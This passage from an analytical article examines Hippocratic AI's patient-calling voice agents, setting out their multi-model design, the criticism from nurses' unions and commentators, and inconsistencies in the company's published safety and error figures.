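# Hippocratic AI's patient phone agents: the criticism and the company's replies

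## What Hippocratic AI sells, and who has criticised it

Hippocratic AI, founded in 2023 and based in Palo Alto, California, makes software voice agents that phone patients and talk with them. Hospitals, health insurers and drug companies buy the service to give patients reminders, ask them questions, explain information and handle scheduling. The agents run on Polaris, the company's family of large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies). Hippocratic AI markets its agents as the safest in healthcare. Nurses' unions, journalists and technology commentators dispute the figures behind that claim and the company's comparison of its agents with human nurses. They also question how such calls affect patients' trust.

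### What happens on a call

*Polaris*, Hippocratic AI's first technical paper (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024), describes three sample calls: a check before a colonoscopy, a follow-up after a hospital stay for heart failure, and a regular call to someone with chronic kidney disease.

The heart-failure script best illustrates the work. The agent confirms the patient's name and date of birth, goes through each medicine and its dose, and asks about diet. It then asks about breathlessness, chest pain, a dry cough and swelling in the feet or legs. It also asks whether the patient has gained more than two pounds in a day or five in a week, and whether they need extra pillows at night. Most of these questions look for retained fluid, a sign that the heart is not pumping well. The researchers also want the agent to pick up indirect signs, such as a patient saying that their shoes no longer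 fit, which may mean their ankles are swollen.

A call before a colonoscopy is more about logistics and whether the patient is following the doctor's instructions. A medication call compares what the patient reports taking with what the doctor prescribed, and the differences can be small. For example, taking 40 mg of Lasix, a drug that clears fluid, twice a day gives the same daily total as taking 80 mg once, but the doctor ordered only one of these.

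The range of calls has since grown. In *Hippocratic AI lands $126M series C to expand patient-facing AI agents*, a Fierce Healthcare interview from November 2025, the chief executive, Munjal Shah, listed intake questions and post-surgical follow-up for hospitals; benefit confirmations and yearly health-risk questionnaires for insurers; and pre-screening for clinical trials for drug companies. The agents had also phoned thousands of New Yorkers during hot weather and arranged cars to cooling centres for those who needed them. Shah estimated that 200,000 such calls would take 50,000 nurses at short notice. That is only four calls per nurse, so the estimate looks inflated, but it is plausible that few health systems could staff such an effort with people.

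### Why the agents do not diagnose

The company calls its work "non-diagnostic". Mukherjee and colleagues use the term for conversations that neither reach a diagnosis nor feed a clinical decision, such as asking whether a patient is taking their tablets. In MedCity News' *Meet the Startup Promising to Deliver the 1st Healthcare-focused Generative AI Model* (2023), Shah gave safety as the reason for this limit. Two and a half years later, he told Fierce Healthcare that AI agents were still not safe enough to do a physician's work. In *Built For Trust*, a page for prospective customers, the company also rules out prescribing, hospice care, mental health disorders and children under two. Experience may partly explain the hospice exclusion. In NEJM AI's November 2026 podcast episode *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, Shah describes a hospice-related use in which the technology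 did not give families the emotional support they needed.

Limiting the agents to non-diagnostic calls keeps them away from some of the most dangerous mistakes in medicine, but the limit is less clear than the term suggests. In one of the paper's examples, the agent tells a patient that a blood-sugar result is within the normal range. An agent that hears about chest pain has to decide whether to treat it as routine or fetch a nurse, and that decision has clinical consequences. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves write that non-diagnostic calls must still be medically accurate.

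### One model talks, the others check

Hippocratic AI calls its design a "constellation". Speech recognition turns the patient's words into text, and a main model, the only one that talks to the patient, drafts the reply. Meanwhile, specialist models, each with a single job such as checking medicines or laboratory results, process the conversation and send the main model facts or flag problems. Another program turns the finished reply into speech. If the patient starts talking again, the system discards its unfinished work and starts again with the new words.

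Suppose a patient says they take dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, and asks whether a haemoglobin A1c of 5 (a measure of average blood sugar) is normal. The laboratory specialist model supplies the normal range and the patient's previous result, 6.5. The medication specialist model supplies the fact that dulaglutide lowers A1c. The main model combines these in one answer.

For some questions, such as those that depend on a database, the main model waits for the specialist. Other specialists work in the background, and their notes reach the main model only on a later turn, so an objection can arrive after the patient has heard the sentence it concerns. This arrangement keeps the conversation quick, which matters on the phone. Mukherjee and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists can raise false alarms and that two of them can give the main model conflicting instructions.

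In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, a later paper from the company, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) defend the design by arguing that a single model loses track in long conversations and that separate checks can catch what it misses. The checks are not fully separate, though, because the models depend on the same speech recognition. If it mishears a drug's name, the specialist models may check the wrong drug. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge much of this, tracing many apparent reasoning errors to misheard speech.

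Three terms recur in the dispute:

- A **hallucination** is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Reducing hallucinations is one of the specialists' main purposes.
- A **harm grade** is a reviewer's rating of wrong advice by what it might cause: no harm, minor harm, severe harm or death. The company's reviewers are US-licensed clinicians who make test calls in which they play the patient, so the grade is a judgement about possible harm and not a record of injuries.
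- **Escalation** is the handing of a call to a human, either at once or for later review. One specialist has the job of spotting when a call needs a person, and in urgent cases the agent transfers the patient to a nurse mid-call.

### From launch to Polaris 6

Shah told MedCity News that the idea came from a walk in December 2022 with Hemant Taneja, head of the investment firm General Catalyst, when both were impressed by ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023, Hippocratic AI (2023) announced its launch with $50 million from General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz, another investment firm. It also reported that its model had beaten GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 105 of 114 healthcare exams and certifications. In the same announcement, Shah promised that no agent would take on a role until the professionals who do that job agreed it was ready and safe.

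Polaris 1 followed in March 2024 and the first commercial product in June. On 9 January 2025 Hippocratic AI announced $141 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.64 billion. It said it had agreed with its founding hospital partners not to launch until the product was as safe as a human nurse, and that Polaris 2 had reached that standard. When the company released Polaris 3, a set of 22 models, in March 2025, it counted 1.85 million patient calls made with Polaris 1 and 2 together. That combined figure doesn't show how many patients spoke to Polaris 1 before the company judged its product as safe as a nurse.

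In November 2025 Hippocratic AI raised a further $126 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and reported more than 50 clients in six countries (Hippocratic AI, 2025). It announced the current generation, Polaris 6 Ultra, on 2 November 2026 (Hippocratic AI, 2026). According to Pennic (2026), Polaris 6 Ultra has a main model, 30 specialist models and 142 monitors that watch live calls. The main model plans the next sentence while the voice is still speaking, so that it can adjust to a reluctant patient without an awkward pause. The system logs each planning decision for clinicians to review.

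The latest figure for calls made by the agents is 10 million, from *Hippocratic AI Scales to 10 Million Patient Calls at 99.9% Clinical Safety*, published on 27 May 2026 by DigitalOcean, Hippocratic AI's cloud provider. The same announcement gives more than 180 million patient "interactions". By November, Hippocratic AI's home page, *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*, put interactions at 323 million, a figure Pennic reports as "conversations". None of these sources defines an interaction, but it clearly cannot mean a completed call, because there were roughly 18 interactions for every call in the May figures.

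The company's other figures look different depending on whether they are compared with interactions or calls. According to the home page, agents have appropriately passed more than 31,000 patients to nursing care. That is about one patient per 10,000 interactions, based on the total of 323 million. It would be about one per 320 calls based on the May total of 10 million, and the rate would be somewhat lower based on whatever the total is now.

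### The critics

Michelle Mahon of National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, argued that hospitals had been waiting for something legitimate enough to replace nurses, and that "the entire ecosystem is designed to automate, de-skill and ultimately replace caregivers". She was quoted in an Associated Press report that Euronews published as *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back*. The union has an interest in the matter because its members' jobs are at stake, but it also has direct knowledge of how hospitals introduce such tools. It has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations calling for a say in their use.

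Mahon's criticism extends beyond Hippocratic AI. The Associated Press singled out the company for its early advertising, which compared a $9 hourly rate with a nurse's pay, and the company declined the AP's request for an interview. But the AP's example of dangerous advice came from a hospital's computer system, not a phone agent. The system's sepsis alert, if followed, would have had a Nevada nurse give a dialysis patient too much fluid.

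Thomas Dinsmore, a commentator with long experience of machine-learning software, criticised the company by name in a scathing Substack essay in spring 2025. Dinsmore objected that clinicians had tested the system but real patients had not, that a seller cannot credibly grade its own product, and that outsiders cannot test a proprietary one. Dinsmore's son died by suicide after stopping prescribed medication, and the medical team had never called to check on him. Dinsmore wants health systems to make such calls, but thinks they work because they show a patient that someone cares, which a bot cannot do. The essay ends with the hope that the company fails, so it is not a neutral audit, but its points about testing do not depend on its tone.

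Because the company called its hospitals "partners", Dinsmore inferred that they were using the agents for free. The editor of the trade site Telecare Aware agreed, claiming personal knowledge, in *Are Hippocratic AI and AI “nurses” the wave of the future*. However, the company had announced in January 2025 that it had signed contracts with 23 health systems, insurers and drug companies. Neither of its 2025 funding announcements gives revenue figures, so the charge was hard to settle at the time. The company had more than 50 clients by that November, so it now seems less likely that all its hospitals use the agents for free.

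Dinsmore and Shah both suggest that nurses now do little of the work the agents would take on. Dinsmore argues that nurses spend little time on the patient education that the agents do best, so automating it saves little. Shah's example is heat-wave calls, which hospitals do not make today. Shah sees such work as an unmet need, though Dinsmore thinks no hospital has a budget for it. If they are right about how little of it nurses do, the threat to nursing jobs is smaller than Mahon fears, at least while the agents make only such calls.

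Sergei Polevikov, who writes the newsletter *AI Health Uncut*, has founded health-AI companies, so he knows the trade but may also have a competitor's interest. According to a summary on the trade site Telecare Aware, his long article on Hippocratic AI criticises the agents for fitting poorly with hospital workflows and record systems and for needing human nurses to "babysit" them. The site's editor added that the voices in the company's recorded demonstrations were warm and uncannily human, but that the people playing patients never raised several conditions at once or strayed far from the expected questions.

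Few independent clinicians or bioethicists have joined this argument. The Associated Press quoted two nursing academics, Michelle Collins of Loyola University and Roschelle Fritz of the University of California, Davis, but both spoke about AI tools in general. Fritz doubted that chatbots suit the very sick, who need most of the care. Her doubt is relevant to Hippocratic AI because the company's first examples included heart failure and kidney disease. Most clinicians who discuss Hippocratic AI by name run organisations that use it. Roxanna Gapstur, a nurse by training and the chief executive of WellSpan Health, has said that WellSpan already considers its agent part of the care team. WellSpan is both an investor in the company and a customer, as are Universal Health Services and Cincinnati Children's Hospital.

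### How the company answers

Hippocratic AI seldom rebuts its critics point by point. Readers usually have to piece together its reply to a particular objection from technical papers by its staff, product announcements with new safety figures, interviews with Shah, and posts by its chief nursing officer, Amy McCarthy, on how the agents can relieve burnout and support nurses. The company has also set up advisory councils of nurses, physicians and industry figures.

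Hippocratic AI has changed how it talks about replacing clinicians, the subject of Mahon's charge. In 2023 Shah told MedCity News that language models could fill clinical roles, including those of dieticians and maternity nurses. In April 2026, announcing a product called Nurse Co-Pilot, the company wrote: "The AI is the tool; the nurse is the clinician." By November, in the interview with NEJM AI, Shah was refusing to call an agent a nurse.

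## How the company measures safety, and what critics dispute

Hippocratic AI's claim to be the "safest" rests mainly on its correct-advice rate, the share of calls in which reviewers found no incorrect medical advice. On its home page, the company puts this rate at 99.90% for Polaris 6, classes the other 0.10% of calls as wrong but harmless, and reports no incidents of harm since it began. In *Built For Trust*, it also calls its product the only healthcare AI "clinically validated on its outputs", meaning that clinicians graded what the agents said on calls, whereas most vendors rely on academic benchmarks. In *Polaris 4*, Mukherjee (2025) called the agents "clinically safer" than the average human clinician doing the same tasks.

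Dinsmore objected in an essay that the testing left out real patients, that the company graded itself, and that outsiders cannot benchmark a proprietary model. The company has published a good deal since then, and some of it is relevant to each objection.

### The 2024 study

The comparison with nurses comes from the company's first technical paper. Mukherjee and colleagues recruited more than 1,100 US-licensed nurses and more than 130 physicians, and the system phoned them. Each participant played a patient with an assigned background and reason for the call, adding details from experience. Participants knew that the caller was an AI still in development. The researchers excluded anyone whose initial calls lasted fewer than twenty turns, or about four minutes, which left just over 3,475 conversations.

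In a survey afterwards, participants judged whether the advice contained anything incorrect and, if so, how much harm it might cause. Nurses found nothing incorrect in 96.94% of Polaris's calls, and physicians in 96.20%.

For a human baseline, the researchers randomly chose 60 of the nurses to make further calls with a separate team of human nurses, who had the same background notes and objectives. The raters found nothing incorrect in only 81.16% of these calls, wrong but harmless advice in 14.72%, and advice that could cause minor harm in 4.12%. They found no risk of severe harm in any of the calls, whereas for Polaris, nurses found such a risk in 0.04% of calls and physicians in 0.15%. Those two rates probably represent very few calls. The physicians' percentages are consistent with a total of 685 calls, which would make 0.15% a single call.

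Trained nurses gave some wrong advice on nearly one call in five, which is surprising. They had no specialist models to look up drug limits or laboratory ranges, which may explain part of the gap. The raters could also tell whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and may have held a colleague to a stricter standard.

Mukherjee and colleagues chose nurses as test patients because they wanted expert judgements, which reasonably answers part of Dinsmore's complaint. A patient often cannot tell that a dose is wrong, and it would be hard to justify trying an unproven system on sick people first. But clinicians know better than most patients which symptoms matter and how to describe them.

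*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an independent randomised study, tested other models both alone and with members of the public. Alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. When 1,298 people worked through the same ten scenarios, those who used the models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those who used a source of their own choice. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure. The drop might be much smaller for Polaris, because a Hippocratic AI agent leads the call and does not diagnose, whereas the study's participants had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. The study is still a good reason to want results from real patients.

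### Three tiers of review

The company later built a larger testing programme, which it calls "Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models" (RWE-LLM), although the calls are simulated. According to the 2025 preprint *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, 6,234 clinicians with an average of 11.5 years' experience made more than 307,000 calls, or about 49 each.

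Mukherjee and colleagues describe three tiers of review in their 2026 paper. A clinician talks to the agent and flags anything that seems unsafe or wrong. Specially trained nurses on the company's internal team then decide whether each flag is clinically valid and how severe the error is. Physicians in emergency medicine and primary care settle the hard cases. The company uses the confirmed errors to improve the system and continues testing on the next version.

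The rate of correct advice rose from about 80% before Polaris to 99.38% for Polaris 3. Over the three Polaris versions, the rate of advice that might cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.13% and then 0.07%. The rate of severe-harm advice rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%.

This is a serious effort, since few companies can have paid thousands of clinicians to hold whole conversations with a product, and a conversation tests things that an exam question cannot. The weak point is the first tier, because the later tiers see a call only if the clinician on the line flagged something. That clinician has to play a role and listen for mistakes at the same time. Omissions, such as a follow-up question the agent should have asked, are probably the easiest errors to miss. The company could estimate how many errors the clinicians miss by having a second clinician check a random sample of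 unflagged calls, but the preprint's abstract mentions no such check.

Dinsmore's worry about self-grading applies most clearly to the second tier. The nurses who can overrule a flag work for the company, and the abstract gives no figure for how often they do so. Testing and training also overlap somewhat. Parikh (2026), in *Why a Frontier Model Isn't Enough*, explains that clinicians label the system's failures and the company then trains its models on them. This is a sensible way to improve a product, but it makes the test results a less reliable measure of safety, because a system may do better on the kinds of cases its testers favour than on cases nobody thought to try.

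### Figures that do not match

The company's documents disagree about several of these rates.

| System | Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024 | RWE-LLM preprint, 2025 | Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Polaris | – | about 80% | about 80% |
| Polaris 1 | 96.94% (nurse raters), 96.20% (physician raters) | 96.79% | 93.23% |
| Polaris 2 | – | 98.75% | 98.75% |
| Polaris 3 | – | 99.38% | 99.38% in a table; 99.58% in the text for the "final version" |
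| Polaris 4 | – | – | 99.90% |
| Human nurses | 81.16% | – | 81.16% |

The largest gap concerns Polaris 1. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* repeats the preprint's figure of 96.79%, which almost certainly comes from the 2024 study. Pooling about four of that study's nurse ratings with every physician rating gives 96.79% and also reproduces the preprint's rates for minor and severe harm.

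The 93.23% seems to come from a larger set of calls than the 2024 study used. In the 2026 paper's table, Polaris 1 has a severe-harm rate of 0.32% and a risk-of-death rate of 0.06%. In 2024 the severe-harm rates were lower and no rater had given the death grade. The 2026 text gives very similar harm rates for "early iterations", with error margins that imply about 13,000 calls, nearly four times as many as in 2024. If so, about seven calls contained advice that reviewers thought could kill someone. The additional calls may have included early builds, or short calls of the kind the 2024 study left out, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not explain the change. They deserve credit for publishing the worse figures, which matter because Polaris 1 made some of the company's first calls to patients.

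The 99.58% figure looks like a revision of the Polaris 3 result. Mukherjee and colleagues cite the same preprint for it, but they report 306,965 interactions and 6,527 clinicians, while the preprint's abstract lists slightly more calls and about 300 fewer clinicians. Because the call totals are so close, both figures probably come from the same dataset, with some cleaning in between. The change lowers the share of calls with wrong advice from 0.62% to 0.42%, or by about a third.

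Polaris 2 has a second figure. Parikh wrote in *Our Safety Focused Healthcare LLM is Now Patented* that it correctly answered 99.02% "of questions posed". A rate per question should be higher than a rate per call, because one wrong answer makes the whole call count as wrong, but the gap here is too small for that to be the full explanation. Parikh's 2026 article points out that a model with 98% accuracy on each of ten steps gets all ten right less than 82% of the time. By the same calculation, 99.02% per question would mean about 91% for a ten-question call, well below the per-call figure of 98.75%. The two figures probably come from different tests.

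Hippocratic AI's *Clinical Research* page mistakenly describes the 307,000 calls as "real patient calls". They were test calls, as Shah said in the Polaris 3 announcement. Anyone who read only the research page would think the company had already met Dinsmore's objection about real patients.

### The human baseline, two years later

The 2026 paper compares Polaris 4 with "Human Clinicians", who score 81.16%. All the human figures match the 2024 ones to two decimal places, so this is clearly the old result from 60 nurse raters under a broader name. Mukherjee and colleagues add a footnote saying that licensed physicians and nurses made the assessment, but in 2024 they had written that physicians did not evaluate the human nurses. The confusion may have started with Mukherjee's table caption in *Polaris 2.0*, which describes the system as measured against human nurses "as evaluated by US licensed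 physicians and nurses". Both groups did rate Polaris, and Mukherjee and colleagues may have accidentally applied the phrase to the human nurses in the footnote.

The footnote matters less than the fact that Polaris's scores and the human nurses' score are no longer directly comparable. The human nurses' score came straight from survey answers. Polaris's later scores came from a process in which internal nurses could reject a flag, and nobody appears to have reviewed the human nurses' calls in the same way. The mix of calls has also changed, since the human nurses handled the same clinical scenarios as Polaris 1, while today's agents also make appointments and deliver normal test results, which offer fewer chances to give wrong medical advice.

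The human baseline is least reliable for the most serious errors. In January 2025 the company announced that Polaris 2 was as safe as a human nurse, yet in the 2026 table Polaris 2 has a severe-harm rate of 0.10% and the human nurses have none. The nurses' sample was too small to show that they were safer. If reviewers find no cases in *n* calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For example, if each of the 60 nurses had rated five calls with a human, finding no severe errors in those 300 calls would be compatible with a true rate of 1%, ten times the rate for Polaris 2.

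### From simulated calls to live ones

In the 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues report the 99.9% rate for Polaris 4 "across all connected calls", and in their abstract they link it to more than 10 million real patient calls. If people checked those calls, this would answer most of Dinsmore's complaint about real patients, but it is unclear who or what checked them.

People cannot have listened to all of the company's patient calls. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, wrote in a post introducing RWE-LLM that over 95% of patient calls could run on "auto-pilot". Software scores every call. Mukherjee and colleagues include tone, empathy, coherence and adherence to policy among the qualities it rates, but not medical accuracy. Parikh warns that asking a general-purpose AI judge whether the system made a mistake "does not work", because the judge is as likely to err as the system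 was. Parikh thinks an automated check can succeed if the question is narrower or the model is slower and stronger. That is plausible, but readers would need to see how often such checks agree with clinicians who review the same calls.

Parikh says clinicians review some live calls. The clearest figure is from late 2025, when people reviewed a random 2.5% of live calls to check whether the agent had filled in forms correctly. The 2026 paper's chapters on clinical safety and evaluation give no equivalent figure for medical advice. In *Built For Trust*, Hippocratic AI says its live calls confirm the simulated results, but it doesn't give the data.

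The company also reports almost the same figure for simulated calls. Its home page lists 99.90% for Polaris 6 alongside a total of 775,000 test calls. *Voice, Safety, and Latency* (Muppalla, Perkari and Jhaveri, 2026) gives 99.89% for Polaris 5, again citing clinicians' test calls. It is unclear whether live and simulated calls produce such similar results or whether the company has described one kind of evidence as the other.

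The 99.9% figure also depends on which calls are counted. In one programme to deliver normal mammogram results, the agent connected with 5,019 patients but completed the conversation with only 2,734. If the figure covers every connected call, as Mukherjee and colleagues' wording suggests, many of the successes may be calls in which the agent had little chance to give wrong advice, such as those where the patient hung up after the greeting.

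Even if the error rate of 0.1% is right, 10 million calls would include 10,000 with incorrect medical advice. The company's reviewers grade all such errors as harmless, and many probably are.

It is harder to tell how many serious errors the testing could have missed. The error margin on the 99.58% figure implies about 64,000 simulated calls, and reviewers found no advice in them that risked severe harm. The 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about one in 21,000, or roughly 470 calls in 10 million, though the true rate could be zero. The rule assumes that the calls are independent and that reviewers catch every serious error. Each clinician made dozens of calls and some errors surely went unnoticed, so the true limit is probably higher. Reviewers would have to check three million calls and find no serious errors to bring the limit below one in a million. Muppalla and colleagues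 concede that "five nines" reliability, or 99.999%, remains an aspiration.

Unlike the harm grades, the claim of zero harm incidents depends on somebody noticing and reporting an injury. A patient who takes the wrong dose two days after a call may never connect the mistake to the call.

The company's early figures show that these measures can differ widely. Polaris 1 and 2 made 1.85 million patient calls. At the 0.10% severe-harm rate that reviewers found for Polaris 2, about 1,850 of those calls would have contained dangerous advice. Live calls may have been much simpler than the simulated ones, patients may have ignored the advice, a clinician may have corrected it in time, or some harm may have gone unreported. A count of zero incidents is reassuring only if the company has a reliable way of finding them, and its marketing does not describe one.

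### Whether outsiders can test it

Dinsmore overstates the case in calling independent benchmarks of proprietary models impossible. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes how researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's closed health product, without needing to see inside the model. They wrote 60 clinical scenarios across 21 specialties, and three independent physicians set the correct level of urgency for each. The researchers then varied details such as the patient's race or lack of insurance, ran 960 interactions and compared the product's recommendations with the physicians' consensus.

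An outside team would probably need the cooperation of Hippocratic AI or one of its customers to test Polaris, because it reaches patients through hospitals, insurers and drug companies. The Mount Sinai study also weakens the company's claim that only its product has had clinical testing of its outputs. Hippocratic AI's testing programme is far larger, but independent physicians have now judged a rival's answers too.

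Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* compares Polaris with other firms' models. Licensed clinicians labelled the correct answers, and three nurses independently labelled each of the 3,400 transcripts used to test escalation. This is more transparent than publishing only a headline percentage, and the company gives a confidence interval for the escalation result. Most of the other tests are much smaller, averaging about 160 examples, and a perfect score on 160 examples is still consistent with a true error rate of nearly 2%. Hippocratic AI also chose and ran the tests itself, so Dinsmore's objection to vendors' benchmarks still applies.

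The 2026 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues has a section on "external validation", but it relies on case studies from health-plan customers, for which they cite the company's own safety framework. The other studies on the company's research page cover topics such as fall risk, cancer screening and nurse education. RWE-LLM is the only study there that measures how often the agents give correct medical advice, and the page lists no outside audit of that result.

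## Wrong medication advice, invented answers and unequal accuracy across languages

A single example shows how a wrong answer comes about better than an overall rate of correct advice does. Suppose a man with stage 3b chronic kidney disease tells the agent that he has been taking Advil for headaches. Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, which can further damage weak kidneys, so the agent should tell him to avoid it. In their 2024 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues describe the steps between such a remark and the agent's reply in enough detail to show where an error could keep the agent from warning him.

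### From the remark to the reply

When a patient mentions a drug such as Advil, speech recognition first has to recognize the name over the phone, perhaps with a television on in the room. The medication specialist consists of two models. The first, the medication detector, reads every turn of the conversation and lists any drugs it finds. The researchers trained it on brand names, generic names and common misspellings, while trying to limit false alarms. If it misses a drug, no drug check starts and the main model has to answer from its own knowledge. If the name is unclear, the agent asks the patient to clarify or spell it.

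Next, the system looks for the drug in the patient's record and in physician-approved tables of what to avoid with each condition. The tables rule out ibuprofen for this patient because he has kidney disease. But if another hospital diagnosed the disease and the diagnosis isn't in this record, the system won't rule the drug out. When a drug appears in neither the record nor the tables, the agent sensibly tells the patient to ask a health professional.

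The second model, the dosage evaluator, judges whether the reported dose is correct, high or low. This is hard because patients leave out details. In the paper's example, a patient takes 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day, and the agent fetches a nurse because the total exceeds 3,200 mg, the usual daily maximum for prescribed ibuprofen. The US label for over-the-counter ibuprofen sets a limit of 1,200 mg a day unless a doctor advises otherwise, and the example doesn't show what the agent would do about a dose between the two limits.

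The main model can leave out part of the specialist model's finding when it replies to the patient. In one of the paper's examples, a patient takes digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic dose is only slightly higher than its useful dose, and sometimes takes a second tablet in case they forgot the first. The specialist model correctly flags this as too much. The main model then restates the right dose, but warns only of "certain side effects" and asks how many tablets the patient takes each day.

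A headache is also a symptom, so it may activate the human-intervention specialist, which has three models. The first detects symptoms, and has to distinguish a sore neck from a problem at work described as "a pain in the neck". The second tracks whether the agent has asked all the follow-up questions, and the third determines whether to transfer the call. If a patient plays down a bad headache, all three models could make errors.

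After the call, the system writes a summary for the care team. The paper includes a sample for a kidney patient who takes Advil (ibuprofen) for "on and off headaches". The summary lists the dose as unknown and has a box ticked for medication education, but it does not mark the drug as unsafe for him. A nurse would have to spot it in a list of six medicines. The list also includes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that makes ibuprofen riskier for the kidneys.

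### How often the checks failed in 2024

Mukherjee and colleagues tested most of these skills with conversation snippets ending in a test remark, and nurses graded the replies. For garbled drug names, nurses made test calls. The table shows the share of correct results.

| Test | GPT-4 | Polaris 1 | Human nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a prescribed dose | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotting an over-the-counter drug that is wrong for the patient's condition | 56% | 89% | 46% |
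| Spotting an excessive over-the-counter dose | 38% | 82% | 58% |
| Working out a garbled drug name | 91% | 96% | – |

The Advil remark belongs in the second row, where Polaris failed about one time in nine and the human nurses failed more than half the time. That result supports the company's case for its product. However, Polaris had the physician-approved tables, and GPT-4 was tested without the specialist models. Mukherjee and colleagues do not say whether the nurses could look anything up, or how many test cases each row contains.

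The paper's error analysis is of limited use because it never shows readers an example of a failure. It prints four medication exchanges, and the researchers consider Polaris's response acceptable in all four. The scoring also seems lenient. One patient with heart failure and high blood pressure had started taking Zyrtec-D, an allergy medicine that can raise blood pressure. GPT-4 called it generally safe and suggested closer monitoring. The researchers write that the drug would generally not be recommended for such a patient, yet they scored GPT-4's answer as correct.

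In another exchange, a patient who should take 40 mg of Lasix twice a day took 80 mg in the morning by mistake. Both systems restated the prescription, and the researchers judged both replies appropriate. Neither reply told her whether to skip the evening tablet, which would bring her total for the day to 120 mg. Polaris might have raised this on its next turn, but the test covered only one turn.

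### The 2026 comparison

The company's best evidence for its layered design comes from the April 2026 paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, which compares the error rates of GPT-4o, Polaris's main model alone and the full Polaris 4 constellation.

| Errors in | GPT-4o | Main model alone | Full constellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Escalation decisions | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
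| Medical speech recognition | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Clarifying unclear speech | 24.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |

Mukherjee and colleagues chose GPT-4o because many voice-agent developers used it by default. It is a 2024 model, so the comparison doesn't show how current general models perform. The comparison between the main model and the constellation is more informative. Adding the specialists appears to cut medication errors roughly 300-fold.

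Some of that improvement may come from how the researchers counted errors. They give Polaris 4's specialist error rates as 0.005% for laboratory results and vital signs, 0.01% for medications and 0.07% for escalation. These add up to close to the 0.10% of all connected calls that contained any wrong advice, so they look like shares of all calls, including the many in which nobody mentions a medicine. If the main model's 3.1% is a share of medication questions, it is not comparable with the 0.01% for medications.

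Hippocratic AI's later product page, *Polaris 5.0*, adds to this doubt. It scores the same Polaris 4 at 87.19% on "drug safety", which covers confused drug names, interactions, unsuitable drugs and doses. That is a failure rate of nearly 13%, compared with 0.01% in the paper. The page's escalation score is 95.56%, a failure rate of over 4%, compared with 0.07% in the paper.

The page does not define its tests, but they probably concentrate on hard cases, while the paper's rates cover everyday calls, so both sets of figures could be right. For the medication figures to be consistent, though, cases that hard would have to come up in only about one call in 1,300. Otherwise, the reviewers of everyday calls missed some errors. The page lists Polaris 5 at 99.95% on drug safety and 99.75% on escalation, which is a large improvement as measured by the company's own test.

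### When every checker gets the same wrong word

The speech recognition error rate is 7.3% with or without the constellation. Suppose a patient says "hydroxyzine", an allergy drug, and the transcript reads "hydralazine", which lowers blood pressure. The detector finds a real drug, the dosage evaluator checks a real dose, and every specialist model may approve an answer about the wrong medicine.

Most misheard words are harmless, and the company reports a much lower error rate of 0.5% for drug names and numbers. Its speech recogniser also uses the patient's known medicines, address and date of birth. This should help it recognise those medicines, but it might mistake a new drug's name for a similar one the patient already takes.

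Auditors can also miss mishearings. Mukherjee and colleagues describe safety reviews of transcripts and escalation logs. A reviewer who reads "hydralazine" followed by correct advice about hydralazine has no reason to suspect an error unless they also listen to the recording. The company's late-2025 audit of forms, which gives some idea of the scale, found at least one wrong entry in about one call in 200. In 60% of those calls, the cause was speech recognition or the surrounding software, not the model that fills in the form.

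The company's answer is to have the agent ask the patient a specific question, such as whether it heard the name correctly, when the recogniser has low confidence or a drug or dose seems implausible. Mukherjee and colleagues report that clarification failures fall from 7.8% for the main model to 2.0% for the constellation. These questions are a good safeguard against garbled speech but a weaker one against confident mistakes, because a plausible wrong drug may never trigger a question. For forms, the agent also reads back important entries, including medication names, before saving them.

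Even a read-back depends on the patient recognising the drug's name and the system hearing the reply correctly. Hippocratic AI scored Polaris 4 at 66% on recognising and pronouncing drug names, including the hardest ones, and Polaris 5 at 83%. One-word replies are easy to mishear, so the company added a second check that compares similar-sounding words, such as "no" and "now". It says this cut errors from 2.4% to 0.2%.

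It is unclear which version of Polaris achieved some of these results. The 2026 paper credits the company's own speech recogniser with five improvements, including the 0.5% for drug names and numbers, the 0.2% for single words and the 2.0% for clarification. Hippocratic AI had published the same five pairs of figures in March 2025 to show the improvement from Polaris 2 to Polaris 3. But Mukherjee wrote in November 2025 that Polaris 3 had used off-the-shelf speech recognition, so the 2.0% may predate the company's own recogniser.

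### Invented answers

Hallucinations are easiest to catch when the system can check them against a source. In audits of thousands of scheduling interactions, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the agent told patients about non-existent bookings 0.49% of the time. A verifier that checks the real schedule during the call reduced this to 0.13%. A slower check after the call caught the rest within minutes, so staff could ring the patient back. About one patient in 770 still ended the call believing, at least briefly, in an appointment that did not exist.

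The company applies the same idea to insurance policies. One model discards irrelevant passages before the main model drafts an answer, and another checks whether the remaining text supports the draft. Mukherjee and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 0.01% in offline tests.

Checks against a source work less well when the agent turns correct data into a wrong sentence. In an example that the 2024 paper presents as a success, a kidney patient asks what to order at a restaurant, and Polaris advises limits of 450 calories and 135 grams of fat for the meal. That much fat contains about 1,215 calories. The intended limit was probably 135 calories from fat, which is 15 grams, or 30% of the meal's calories. The agent then suggests a salad, so the mistake would probably have done no harm, but the nutrition specialist missed it, and apparently the researchers did too.

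### Fewer calls passed to humans

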